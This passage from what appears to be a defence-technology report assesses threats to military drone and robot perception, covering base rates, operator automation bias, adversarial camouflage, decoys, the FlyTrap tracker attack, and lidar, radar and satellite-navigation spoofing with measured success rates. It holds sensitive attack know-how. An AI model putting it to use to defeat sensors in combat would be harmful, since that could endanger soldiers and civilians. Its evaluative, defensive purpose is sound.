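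A practical threat model records both the property that the attack breaches first and the one that the mission eventually loses. If the team files the ten figures only under integrity, it may never ask how many halts per trip the supply unit can tolerate. If it files them only under availability, it might buy a faster computer, which would still report the same false people.

### When nearly every vehicle is civilian

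The third calculation concerns the base rate, which is how common the detector's target is. Suppose 1,000 vehicles use a road in a day and 10 of them are military. The detector finds 90 per cent of the military vehicles and wrongly reports 2 per cent of the civilian ones as military, which is its false-positive rate. It therefore reports 9 military vehicles correctly and about 20 civilian ones wrongly. Its precision is 9 out of 29, or about 31 per cent, so more than two in three of its reports are of civilian vehicles.

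Nothing about the detector has to change for this figure to improve or collapse:

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct reports | Civilian vehicles reported as military | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 (road behind the front) | 9 | about 20 | 31% |
| 200 (supply route near the front) | 180 | 16 | 92% |
| 500 (test set with equal classes) | 450 | 10 | 98% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of both classes can truthfully report 98 per cent precision, but the unit that flies the drone behind the front will get 31 per cent because military vehicles are rarer there. Before accepting a precision figure, an assessor should ask what share of the test images showed military vehicles and what share is likely on the mission.

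The enemy can also lower the base rate without touching the detector, by dispersing a column into civilian traffic. Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.2 per cent would raise precision on the quiet road to 82 per cent, but that requires a tenfold improvement, which an attacker could undo by making civilian trucks look military to the detector. Without that improvement, about 20 of every 29 targets proposed by the armed vehicle would be unlawful, and the operator would have to reject them all.

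### Does the operator catch the error?

Many authors trust that operator. Alhajjar recommends keeping humans in or on the loop. The essay states that people who work with an AI system can recognise an adversarial attack and correct the system's behaviour, but it cites no experiment for this. Existing experiments mostly study wrong advice in general, rather than advice made wrong by an enemy who has prepared the scene, and their results conflict.

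Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, distinguishes errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. Missed detections lead to errors of omission, often because of the system's design rather than the operator's bias. The scout drone's full video stays on board until landing, so if the detector misses a truck, even an attentive operator cannot notice it during the flight.

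An operator with live video has a better chance of catching a wrong detection, but boxes on the screen attract attention. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024), a paper on displays for soldiers, notes that imperfect target recognition can increase false alarms, narrow the user's attention and reduce awareness of the wider situation.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most discouraging results on errors of commission. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images marked as enemy or civilian, then saw one image again without its mark and said which it had been. A robot gave a random answer, and participants could change their own before deciding whether to fire a simulated missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment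 (135 people) and 67 per cent in the second (423 people). After disagreement, accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second.

These effects are large, but Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not model military target identification. The participants were students and people recruited online. They were working from memory and had nothing left to check. Those who changed their answers had initially been less sure of them.

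*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, on a task in which they could check the advice they were given. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from wing and tail shapes whether an aircraft was friendly. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where all the features were at least partly visible, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for 702 members of the public of similar age and education.

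Those percentages make both groups look slightly better than they were, because the total includes trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the same paper's statistical model gives 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. Both are still far below 58 per cent. Training may explain part of the gap between cadets and the public, though the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. The gap between the two studies is probably due more to whether people could check the advice. If so, a sharp image beside the box may protect against wrong advice better than a warning about overconfidence.

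Suppose that operators fail as often as the people in these experiments. Of the 20 wrongly reported civilian vehicles in the base-rate example, about 2 would get past the operator at the cadets' rate, and about 12 at the rate in Holbrook's first experiment.

Other evidence suggests that automation bias depends on the task and the people doing it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all tested experts on tasks from their own field, and where studies of that type did find the bias, it was much weaker. But expertise does not always prevent it. The Modern War Institute's *When AI is wrong, will our leaders know?* describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed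 them more often than crews with paper checklists, and talked less with each other before deciding.

Reliable automation can make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. A detector that works well for months therefore leaves its operators poorly prepared for an attack. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots* (2026) found little evidence that the Pentagon monitors how AI tools affect the people who use them.

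Time also limits human checks. Arif points out that a human check slows down systems that armies buy partly for their speed, and that it may work poorly in surveillance, where few people are involved. The time pressure grows with the number of reports. An essay from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) discusses the scale and speed at which software can generate targets as a separate concern from how people respond to each recommendation.

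An operator can also err by rejecting a correct detection. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real targeting system. The researchers set out to test fears of automation bias but found strong evidence of the opposite, a reluctance to follow the algorithm, especially when a strike threatened many civilians. Explaining the system's reasoning reduced this reluctance. Such caution is welcome when the target is a house. However, the participants knew that nobody would die, so their behaviour in combat may differ in either direction.

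Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably too high. Their 516 trials are about as many as 236 cadets would have had in all five easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524). The count therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet already agreed with the advice and had nothing to change.

Operators can make dangerous mistakes by disbelieving a correct detection. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result. An enemy can encourage such disbelief with little effort by causing false alarms. After thirty false alarms from the same stretch of road, an operator may well dismiss the next alarm, even if the enemy has sent a real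 truck this time.

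## Access through the scene: paint, patterns and decoys

Any enemy unit with paint and a few nets already has access through the scene, because a scout drone searching for trucks must view them with whatever changes their crews have made.

An attacker can use that access to mislead the perception system in three ways. A computed pattern lowers the detector's score for the object that carries it. An unusual appearance makes a truck unlike any in the training data. With a decoy, the detector works normally but detects a worthless object. All three may look like paint and canvas from the air, but they require different knowledge of the attacker, and a defence against one may not work against another.

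### Patterns computed against a detector

To compute a pattern, researchers usually start from a detector whose parameters they know. They place a digital pattern on a vehicle in an image, and an algorithm changes the pattern step by step so that the vehicle's score falls. A pattern that works in only one image is of little use, because trucks move, drones circle and the light changes. The algorithm therefore lowers an average over many conditions. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, describe this objective for attacks on car detectors. Slightly simplified, it is:

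min over p of E_c [ S( x(p, c) ) ]

Here p is the pattern and c is one combination of viewing angle, distance and lighting. The image of the patterned vehicle under those conditions is x(p, c), S is the detector's score for the vehicle, and E_c is the average over the conditions the attacker expects.

A pattern that gives a low average detection score can still leave the vehicle exposed from some directions. Suppose pattern A lowers a truck's score to 0.30 from nine directions but leaves it at 0.90 from the tenth, while pattern B lowers it to 0.45 from all ten. Pattern A has the lower average, 0.36 against 0.45, but with a detection threshold of 0.5, the scout drone would find the truck from one direction under pattern A and from none under pattern B. Lou and colleagues therefore gave extra weight to the conditions in which their pattern worked worst. In a driving simulator, with the camera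 5 to 20 metres away, their full-body camouflage cut average precision from 0.61 to 0.07 across six detectors, although they had computed it against only one of them. Average precision fell much less for two larger models trained on very broad image collections, from 0.94 to 0.67 and from 0.90 to 0.74.

An attacker's pattern succeeds much less often when it has to work everywhere. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) tested simulated decals on vehicle roofs seen from almost straight above. The main target was a segmentation model, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes. When a separate decal was computed for each of 24 images, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single printable decal for every vehicle, height and position succeeded in 10 of the same 24. The 24 out of 24 result is an upper bound, since no crew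 can change its decal between frames.

This is also the main reason for caution about *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026). The US Army Research Laboratory funded the work and took part in it. The team used an image generator to repaint cars in aerial photographs of New Zealand, so that each car resembled either its immediate surroundings or something typical of the scene, such as trees beside a car park. One detector's average precision fell from 98.3 per cent to 18.3 per cent with the first method and 27.5 per cent with the second. Camouflage computed against that detector also worked on three others, whose average precision fell from 95–98 per cent to 19–34 per cent.

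These are large effects from paint that looks fairly natural. However, the software repainted each car for each photograph, without modelling the car's three-dimensional shape or changes of viewpoint. Fang and colleagues point out that a moving vehicle would need continual repainting to match its immediate surroundings. Their results show that detectors handle plausible changes of colour badly, but are weak evidence about a single coat of paint seen from a circling drone.

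### An appearance absent from the training data

A truck crew can also confuse a detector without computing a pattern, by welding a cage onto the roof, piling branches on the bonnet or painting the cab in bold stripes. If the training images contain no trucks modified this way, the detector may give the truck a low confidence score. The crew cannot predict the effect without a copy of the detector, but it can learn what works by seeing which trucks return.

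Much of the evidence for this mechanism comes from control experiments in research on computed patterns. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) trained a detector to find cars from above. Its mean average precision on unaltered images was 56.2 per cent. A computed patch on the car roofs reduced this to 6.0 per cent. A random patch in the same place reduced it to 20.0 per cent, a loss about 72 per cent as large as the computed patch caused.

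The four detectors that Shrestha and colleagues tested were much less sensitive. With a computed decal on the roof, they missed between 2.9 and 6.8 per cent of the vehicles they had found without it. An ordinary decal of the same size caused roughly a third to nine-tenths as much loss, depending on the detector. Subtracting that loss leaves at most 2.6 percentage points attributable to the computed design. Without such a control, an assessor cannot tell how much of an attack's success rate comes from the computation.

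An unusual appearance can also make a vehicle easier to find. In the same simulation, the segmentation model missed much of the featureless body of a box truck, and a plain grey square on the roof improved its result in 96 per cent of cases. A crew that paints bold marks on a plain truck similarly risks making it easier to detect.

### Decoys that the detector recognises correctly

A good inflatable truck has the outline, proportions and shadows of a real one, so the detector labels it "truck" with a high score. The detector has done what its developers trained it to do. The error arises when the planner or the operator treats the label as evidence of a real vehicle.

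Training a detector to resist computed patterns does not help it with decoys, and neither does raising its recall. Suppose an enemy parks 10 trucks and 30 decoys along a road, and the detector finds 90 per cent of each. The operator receives 36 reports, 27 of which are decoys. If the detector found everything, the operator would receive 40 reports, 30 of which would be decoys.

Only evidence other than appearance, such as engine heat, movement, wheel tracks or a radar echo, can distinguish a decoy from a real truck. If a fusion rule requires both camera and infrared detections, the enemy must heat the decoy, but the system may then fail to report a real truck with a cold engine.

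The effect of decoys on software is less well documented than their effect on people. An article on the US website War on the Rocks discusses how decoys might affect automated classifiers, but its author runs a decoy company and calls this effect a proposal. A threat model can list the idea, but the article gives no success rate for it.

### From the screen to the road

Most of the figures so far come from purely digital tests. A real pattern has to be printed, then pass through daylight, air, a lens and a camera chip before it reaches the detector, and these steps degrade it. An attacker who can alter frames inside the vehicle avoids all of these losses.

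Woo and Lee compared patches on the roofs of cars with strips on the ground around them. In digital tests, the strips reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present by 85.5 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for the roof patches. In physical tests from a height of about 40 metres, the roof patches did better. Printed roof patches cut the average score to between 20 and 34 per cent of its normal value, while the strips cut it to 43 and 75 per cent. This is probably because a roof patch moves with the car and stays in view, while strips work only in the right position. In tests over a car park, with a drone at about 60 metres, roof patches cut the score to 21, 51 and 75 per cent of normal.

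Such a drop hides a vehicle only if the score falls below the drone's reporting threshold. Suppose a car normally scores 0.90 and the drone reports anything above 0.5. If the score falls to 21 per cent of its normal value, it is 0.19 and the drone does not report the car, but at 75 per cent it is about 0.68 and the drone still does. These percentages are averages, so the scores in individual frames may fall on either side of the threshold.

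The tests used three cars and one detector design from 2018, whose parameters the attackers knew. The table of physical results lists no random patch for comparison. Its caption cites a 2022 paper by Du and colleagues, so the measurements may not be new. The digital and physical tests use different measures, so they show that the ranking changed but not how much effect the patches lost.

Lou and colleagues provide a more direct comparison. They put their camouflage and five rival designs on a 1:24 model car and photographed it from 20 to 50 centimetres away, equivalent to about 5 to 12 metres at full size. In simulation, the detector for which they had computed their camouflage scored an average precision of 0.02 with their design and between 0.11 and 0.35 with the rivals. On the model car, it scored 0.91 without camouflage, 0.28 with their design and between 0.33 and 0.83 with the rivals.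 Their design worked less well in low light, where the detector scored 0.36, than in normal light, where it scored 0.18.

A pattern that works in simulation may therefore fail outdoors, but a designer cannot assume that printing will ruin every pattern. At the distances this model test represents, the supply vehicle on its forest track is a more realistic target than the scout drone.

Fang and colleagues projected their camouflage onto small 3D-printed models instead of printing it. The detector's confidence dropped clearly, but projection in a laboratory is a poor test of how painted camouflage would perform in the rain.

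### Colour, height and viewing angle

Printers cannot reproduce every colour on a screen. Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and found that the printed colours were on average about 46 per cent less saturated than those requested. They then computed decals from the colours the printer could produce and compared them with decals from an idealised palette.

The effect of limiting the ink depended on the target. The printable decal was stronger against three of six segmentation models and clearly weaker against two of four detectors. Further experiments ruled out the number of colours and their saturation as explanations, and the cause remains unknown. A designer should therefore not rely on limited ink as a defence.

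Distance and angle are more dependable limits. The following success rates are for the printable decal against one segmentation model in simulation:

| Viewing conditions | Attack success |
| --- | --- |
| 0–10° from straight down | 28.9% |
| 20–30° | 17.2% |
| 40–50° | 4.0% |
| 60–70° | 0.0% |
| 19–30 m high, nearly straight down | 69.1% |
| 30–40 m | 18.2% |
| 50–63 m | 3.6% |

The decal works less well at an angle partly because the researchers computed it for views from almost straight above. A pattern computed for slanting views could do better there. The decline with height is less specific to this decal, because as the camera climbs, each pixel covers more of the roof, and details smaller than a pixel blend into one average colour.

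The truck in the first worked example was 60 pixels long in the full frame and 10 pixels long after scaling. If the truck is 7 metres long, one pixel covers about 12 centimetres before scaling and 70 afterwards. Fine patterns on it would not reach the detector, although large areas of colour would. The lost detail also leaves the detector less evidence for telling a truck from a decoy.

Shrestha and colleagues also tested a printed decal on die-cast model vehicles. In 21 pairs of photographs at scaled heights within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle every time despite the decal. With so few trials, the decal's true success rate could be as high as 13.3 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/21), at 95 per cent confidence). The simulated rate was 12.1 per cent, and at that rate 21 independent attempts would all fail about 7 per cent of the time. The test therefore cannot show that the attack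 stops working after printing, and the researchers make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

The evidence on aerial detectors conflicts. Woo and Lee found large drops in score with printed patches, while Shrestha and colleagues found almost no advantage over an ordinary decal, even in simulation. The difference may come from the detectors, the vehicles or the constraints on the patterns, and neither team tested the other's designs. A force that needs to know how much such patterns would affect its own drone will have to test that drone.

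### FlyTrap: an umbrella that draws a drone closer

An attacker can also use a pattern against the tracker. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of a paper for the NDSS 2026 security conference, studies drones that follow a person. Many such drones estimate distance from the size of the box that the tracker places around the person. If the box shrinks, the software registers the person as moving away, and the drone flies closer until the box is back to its old size. An attacker who makes the tracker shrink the box to half its length can halve the distance, for example from 12 metres to 6.

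The researchers printed patterns on umbrellas, which a person can open and point at the drone. They tested three commercial drones without knowing the software inside, with ten flights for each:

| Drone | Starting distance | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | Within 9 m in 60% of flights, within 6 m in 30%, no crashes |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Crash in 60% |
| HoverAir | About 2 m | Crash in 80% |

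A net gun has a range of roughly nine metres, and the team used one to catch the DJI Mini 4 Pro. With only ten flights, a result of 60 per cent is compatible with a true rate between about 26 and 88 per cent. The team informed the manufacturers before publishing.

Xie and colleagues also report a 100 per cent success rate in bringing their own drone within 9 metres, using trackers whose parameters they knew. This result is limited because an experimenter carried the drone towards the umbrella by hand, following the tracker's output, and some runs began within 9 metres, as starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres.

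On average, patterns computed for one tracker worked poorly against others. The team scored each pattern on criteria ranging from strict to lenient. Patterns designed to keep working as the drone approached scored 53.6 per cent against the trackers they were computed for, but only 4.0 per cent against other trackers. Patterns without that feature scored 33.9 and 13.1 per cent respectively. Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones. Its pattern belonged to the second group and resembled a standing person, which makes it partly a decoy.

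A low average success rate is poor protection, though, because the attacker needs only one pattern that works. If each pattern had a 10 per cent chance of working against an unknown tracker, and the chances were independent, an attacker with ten patterns would have a 65 per cent chance of having at least one that worked. Anyone who can buy or capture the drone can find out in advance which patterns work.

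The team then tried three published defences on its own trackers:

- PercepGuard checks whether a box's shape and movement fit the object's class. It raised an alarm for 60.7 per cent of the ordinary attacks, but for only 2.8 per cent after the team adapted the pattern to the check.
- VOGUES compares the tracker with a second detector and with the person's pose. Its alarm rate fell from 88.8 to 52.4 per cent. A normal umbrella set it off 66.3 per cent of the time, so it could not separate an attack from rainy weather.
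- VisionGuard looks for abrupt changes in the drone's own movement. In a flight simulation it missed the attack at every setting, because the box shrank smoothly.

The adapted attacks assumed an attacker who knew both the tracker and the defence, and the researchers did not try them on the commercial drones. An assessor should still test a defence against an attacker who knows about it, because that attacker can add the defence to the attack's objective and lower both scores at once.

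The military relevance depends on what the vehicle does with the tracker's output. A ground robot that follows a soldier would have the same weakness if it judged distance by the size of the bounding box, though a lidar could measure the distance independently. An attack drone is meant to close in on its target anyway, so drawing it closer gains the enemy little. The risk for the drone is that its tracker mistakes part of a pattern for the target and the drone steers towards it. The tests with FlyTrap make this plausible at ranges of up to about 20 metres, but they do not show that it works over the last 500 metres of an attack.

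### Striped trucks in Ukraine

In 2026, Russian forces used striped trucks in Ukraine. Outside experts infer that the stripes are meant to confuse the recognition software on Ukrainian drones, but nobody has published measurements of how often a detector misses a striped truck. The response from Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology cluster, points to retraining, in which developers add images of the new pattern to the training data and release an updated model.

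Of the three mechanisms, unusual appearance is the best fit for plain stripes. Computed patterns in the research are usually irregular patches of colour, although an attacker can force them into a more regular design. The stripes may also be aimed at human pilots. Without a test, we cannot rule out that they make the trucks easier to find, as the grey square did with the box truck.

A useful test would fly the same drone past the same truck at the distances and angles of real missions, with the truck in its normal paint, in fresh plain paint as a control, and in stripes. Testers should count the complete passes in which the drone never reports the truck.

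Retraining is a sensible answer to a known pattern, but it takes time. In an invented example, a unit needs seven days to notice that its drones are missing striped trucks. Collecting and labelling images takes five more, training and testing take two, and loading the new model onto thirty drones by cable takes seven. The stripes then work for 21 days, while an enemy crew can repaint a truck in one. In practice, noticing the problem may well be the slowest step, because a missed truck produces no report. If the contractor starts labelling from the detector's own boxes, the truck may also go unlabelled in the new training data.

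A detector retrained on army trucks with bold stripes may also learn to treat the stripes as a sign of a military vehicle, because few civilian trucks have them. The enemy would then have reason to remove the stripes from its trucks and paint them on decoys. The retrained model could endanger civilians whose vehicles have similar markings, so developers need to test it on those vehicles too.

### What to assume about this attacker

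The three mechanisms call for separate entries in the threat model:

| | Computed pattern | Unusual appearance | Decoy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge | A copy of the detector, or a similar one | Only that drones use recognition software | How the real object looks to each sensor |
| Cost | Specialists and computing time once, then printing for each vehicle | Paint, nets or branches | One object per decoy, plus transport and setting up |
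| Visibility to people | Often conspicuous, sometimes natural-looking | Often conspicuous | Low at a distance, higher up close |
| What ends it | Retraining, or a change of detector | Training images that show it | Evidence from another sensor, or visible differences that a model can learn |

The cautious assumption about the enemy's knowledge is again that they will eventually copy the detector from a captured vehicle. The threat model should also cover enemies who know nothing about machine learning, because paint and decoys don't require it. Except for elaborate decoys, these methods cost little per vehicle, and an enemy unit that fears drones has good reason to pay for them.

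There is little research on how visible these patterns are to military operators. In the FlyTrap team's survey of 200 people in the United States, only 5.9 per cent found the umbrella's pattern suspicious, but the respondents were not looking for an attack. Fang and colleagues asked people which of several methods best matched a car to a reference area. People chose the team's own method in 53.1 per cent of comparisons when the reference was the car's immediate surroundings, and in 85.3 per cent when it was typical objects. Neither study measured whether someone watching a road would overlook the vehicle.

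An attentive person with a sharp image will probably notice most bold patterns, but the scout drone's operator receives no image of a truck that the detector missed.

The threat model should give duration in days, from a pattern's first appearance until the last vehicle in service has the updated perception model. A drone that is in a crate during the update and flies the following week is still vulnerable to the old pattern.

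## Access through the sensors: false signals, blinding and timing

An attacker who sends light or radio waves into a sensor needs equipment within range, usually a clear line of sight, and a way to keep the beam on a moving target, whereas paint on a truck needs no attention once it is dry. But sending signals into the sensor lets the attacker hide real objects without touching them, create false ones, and choose when to do so.

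Blinding, called jamming for radio, drowns out the real signal, while spoofing inserts a false one that the sensor treats as real. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of lidar security, compares the two. Blinding a lidar is simple, but it abruptly changes the density of points, and the effect ends when the attacker's signal stops. Spoofing is harder to notice, but the attacker must aim precisely, match the sensor's timing and keep the signal going, which is difficult against a moving vehicle.

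### Cameras

A laser or a strong lamp can saturate part of a camera's image sensor, which hides objects in that part of the image and causes missed detections and lost tracks. The source needs a line of sight to the lens, so it appears in the image as a bright spot that reveals its direction.

In an experiment for *Security and Resilience in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers shone a wide-beam laser into the depth camera of a small test vehicle to disrupt obstacle detection and braking. They recorded the times when the laser was on, together with the vehicle's own data, to develop software that recognises such attacks. The experiment is weak evidence of the laser's range outdoors, where someone has to hold the beam on a lens that bounces along a track. Blinding may also make a vehicle stop, as a false obstacle does, and *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes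 the same risk of theft or tampering.

Light can also insert false detail. Gupta and Passerone describe a test in which sunlight reflected from a round mirror made a classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h. In another, flickering LEDs produced stripes in the image because many cameras read the image sensor row by row, but people looking at the sign noticed nothing. Stray light could also alter the appearance of other objects on a forest track, where there are few traffic signs.

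*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review of 121 papers on cars, ground robots and drones, describes a problem specific to drones. Some drones use a downward-facing camera to measure their movement over the ground. Projected light can make the ground appear to stand still or move, which causes the drone to drift. This works best indoors or at low altitude, so drones are most vulnerable during take-off and landing. According to the review, attacks with light are weaker at close range, because a nearby object fills more of the image and offers more detail to recognise.

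Scratches on a camera's cover can shift its distance estimates. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) tested this by engraving computed scratch patterns on covers and having a car drive towards fixed cameras. Under favourable conditions, the shift in estimated distance was much larger than the normal error. The attacker must briefly touch the vehicle, but will have a chance to do so if it stops often.

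### Thermal cameras

A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that warm objects give off. Ordinary glass blocks most of this radiation, so thermal cameras use special lenses, which block visible light. A visible laser that dazzles a normal camera therefore doesn't affect a thermal one. To dazzle a thermal camera, an attacker needs a source in the infrared band it detects, such as a suitable laser, a flare or a large fire.

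Heat can hide an object without saturating the sensor. Suppose a thermal camera spreads a scene of 10 to 40°C over 256 grey levels. A truck's bonnet that is 5°C warmer than its surroundings differs from them by 43 levels. If a fire comes into view and the software stretches the scale to 310°C, the difference shrinks to 4 levels, and the detector may miss the truck. Better contrast processing reduces the effect.

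The evidence here is limited. Zhang and colleagues leave thermal cameras out of their review, so a project that relies on one should plan its own tests with fires, flares and hot ground.

### Lidar: from a false return to a false distance

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures the time until the reflection arrives. The distance is

R = ct/2

where R is the distance, t the measured time and c the speed of light, about 300 million metres per second. The division by two accounts for the way there and back. A truck 60 metres away returns the pulse after 400 nanoseconds (billionths of a second). If a stronger false pulse arrives after 200, the lidar calculates 30 metres. Each nanosecond of error moves the point by 15 centimetres.

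In an early experiment described in *Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a delayed copy of a wall's lidar echo made the wall appear at the wrong distance. A copy always arrives late, so it cannot make an object appear closer than the attacker's own device. To make an object appear closer than that, the attacker must predict when and where the lidar will fire next. Many newer lidars prevent this by varying their timing at random. Some also send pulses in a pattern that helps distinguish their own reflections from other signals.

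Hiding an object requires less knowledge, because the attacker can flood the lidar with pulses until they overwrite the real returns. The best outdoor measurements come from Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. A person drove a car with a roof lidar along a private road at up to 60 km/h, towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane. A device at the roadside tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away and tried to hide the pedestrian. The team made four runs at each speed. These are the results at 60 km/h for two lidars, the second of which marks its pulses:

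| Distance to pedestrian | First lidar: detected without attack | First lidar: attack success | Second lidar: detected without attack | Second lidar: attack success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |
| 0–10 m | 50% | 85% | 32% | 27% |

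Between 20 and 40 metres, the first lidar's detector found the pedestrian every time without the attack and almost never with it. The second lidar's results are harder to interpret. At 20 to 30 metres, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without the attack, so a 50 per cent success rate may mean that the attack added nothing. Beyond 50 metres, where the detector normally worked perfectly, the attack clearly succeeded.

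In a second test, driving software controlled a small vehicle. At 5 km/h, the vehicle hit an inflatable car, although it normally stopped 7 metres short. At 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The false wall depended on an older lidar with a predictable scan.

Mirrors can create false objects without a laser. In simulations for *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), four mirrors produced a cluster of points that the software misclassified as a car. The vehicle braked, and the gap to the vehicle behind it shrank sharply, which is a concern for supply convoys. The real-world tests took place only at low speed in clear, dry weather.

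In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) manipulated a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference instead of light. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method can alter the point cloud or switch the sensor off, so an optical filter would not fully protect the sensor.

Many ground robots also use lidar to work out where they are, by matching each scan to earlier ones. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked this function on a moving ground robot outdoors, with a device that can follow targets up to 50 metres away. The robot's estimated position was wrong by several metres with every positioning method tested, although the false signals reached only 8 to 10 of the lidar's 32 layers. Such attacks often failed in places with many distinctive features, but *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) reports much better success there, in city streets and indoors, from changing the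 false points over time. The many trunks in a forest may therefore protect the supply vehicle less than its designers hope.

### From a test road to a forest track

Sato and colleagues assumed a flat, straight road and a known lidar height, and their device aimed only from side to side. Its beam was about 10 centimetres across, so a rut that raised or lowered the lidar by 20 centimetres would take it out of the beam. Trees would also interrupt the beam. But the researchers expect vertical tracking to be manageable at low speed, so rough ground makes the attack less reliable without ruling it out.

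Low speed helps both the attacker and the vehicle. At 10 km/h the supply vehicle takes 36 seconds to cover 100 metres, six times as long as the test car at 60 km/h, which gives the attacker more time to aim and correct. But the vehicle can also start braking much later. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so 20 metres at 60 km/h corresponds to about 0.6 metres at 10 km/h, or perhaps 2 metres in mud with some software delay. The relevant attack success rates are therefore those at close range. For the first lidar at 10 km/h, the rate fell from 97 per cent at 20 to 30 metres to 83 per cent at 10 to 20 metres and 59 per cent below 10 metres.

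Interruptions disrupt some attacks more than others. To hide a person, the attacker has to suppress detection in nearly every frame, because a few detections can be enough for the vehicle to start tracking that person. A false wall needs to last only a few frames to trigger hard braking. On rough ground, false stops are therefore more plausible than long concealment, though nobody has yet measured both on a real track.

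### Radar

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance, speed and direction of whatever reflects them, even in smoke and darkness. An attacker can hide objects by drowning their echoes in noise, or transmit fake echoes that create a false object or make a real one appear at a different distance or angle. The attacker can estimate the radar's waveform by listening to it, according to Zhang and colleagues, but moving a false object convincingly takes a continuous sequence of well-timed signals.

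Jamming a radar is more effective at long range. The radar's signal travels to the object and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, while the jammer's signal travels only one way and weakens with the square. If the jammer is beside the object it protects, doubling the distance reduces the echo to a sixteenth but the jamming to a quarter. As the vehicle approaches, the echo grows faster than the jamming, and eventually the radar can detect the object again. A test should record the distance at which that happens and compare it with the distance the vehicle needs to stop.

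### Satellite navigation: the right truck in the wrong place

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position and the exact time from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very weak when they reach the ground. Jamming suppresses them, and spoofing replaces them with false ones, which sometimes match the true position at first and then gradually shift the position the receiver calculates. The attacker can be far away and out of sight of the camera and lidar. A ground-level transmitter can reach an antenna 1.5 metres up from about 5 kilometres away, the limit set by the radio horizon. For a drone at 100 metres, that limit is about 41 kilometres, so the drone is exposed to many more transmitters.

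A false navigation signal can make a drone report objects in the wrong place without affecting its detector. Suppose a scout drone's receiver places it 300 metres too far east. The camera captures a truck, the detector labels it correctly with a score of 0.90, and the tracker confirms it. The software then adds the truck's offset to the drone's false position and reports the truck 300 metres east of where it is. The detector's recall and precision are unchanged, but shells fired at the reported position may land on a farm. Since every object shifts by the same amount, checking the reported positions against a map can help. If a whole column of trucks appears to be crossing a lake, there is good reason to suspect the drone's position.

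Small position errors can mislead software that predicts movement. Zhang and colleagues added an error of less than one metre to a vehicle's own position in recorded driving data. In the example they show, the software then wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the first. They injected the error directly, so the test does not show that an attacker could produce it by radio. They also note that real spoofing is often accurate only to within metres, and that other sensors reduce its effect.

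Cantelli-Forti and Alamleh (2026), in *The Cyber Attack Surface of Unmanned Vehicles*, collect observable signs of such attacks from a body of 1,899 studies. The right-hand column below adds what each sign could mean for perception:

| Observable sign | Possible effect on perception |
| --- | --- |
| Signal strength relative to noise drops without an obstacle or a turn | Position may soon fail |
| The receiver keeps losing and regaining its position | Reported objects jump and tracks break |
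| Position drifts away from inertial or camera-based estimates | Every object shifts by the same amount |
| Signals arrive from directions that do not match the satellites | Position and time may both be false |
| The vehicle's clock changes unexpectedly | Sensor frames no longer match |
| Several vehicles show the same unexplained shift | Their reports confirm each other wrongly |

The reviewers selected most of these studies from titles and abstracts, and checked only 16 uncertain ones in full at that stage. Their review is more useful as a list of signs than as evidence of how common each attack is. The reviewers also warn that much spoofing research relies on the same two sets of recorded signals, so a detector that does well on those recordings may do worse at the front.

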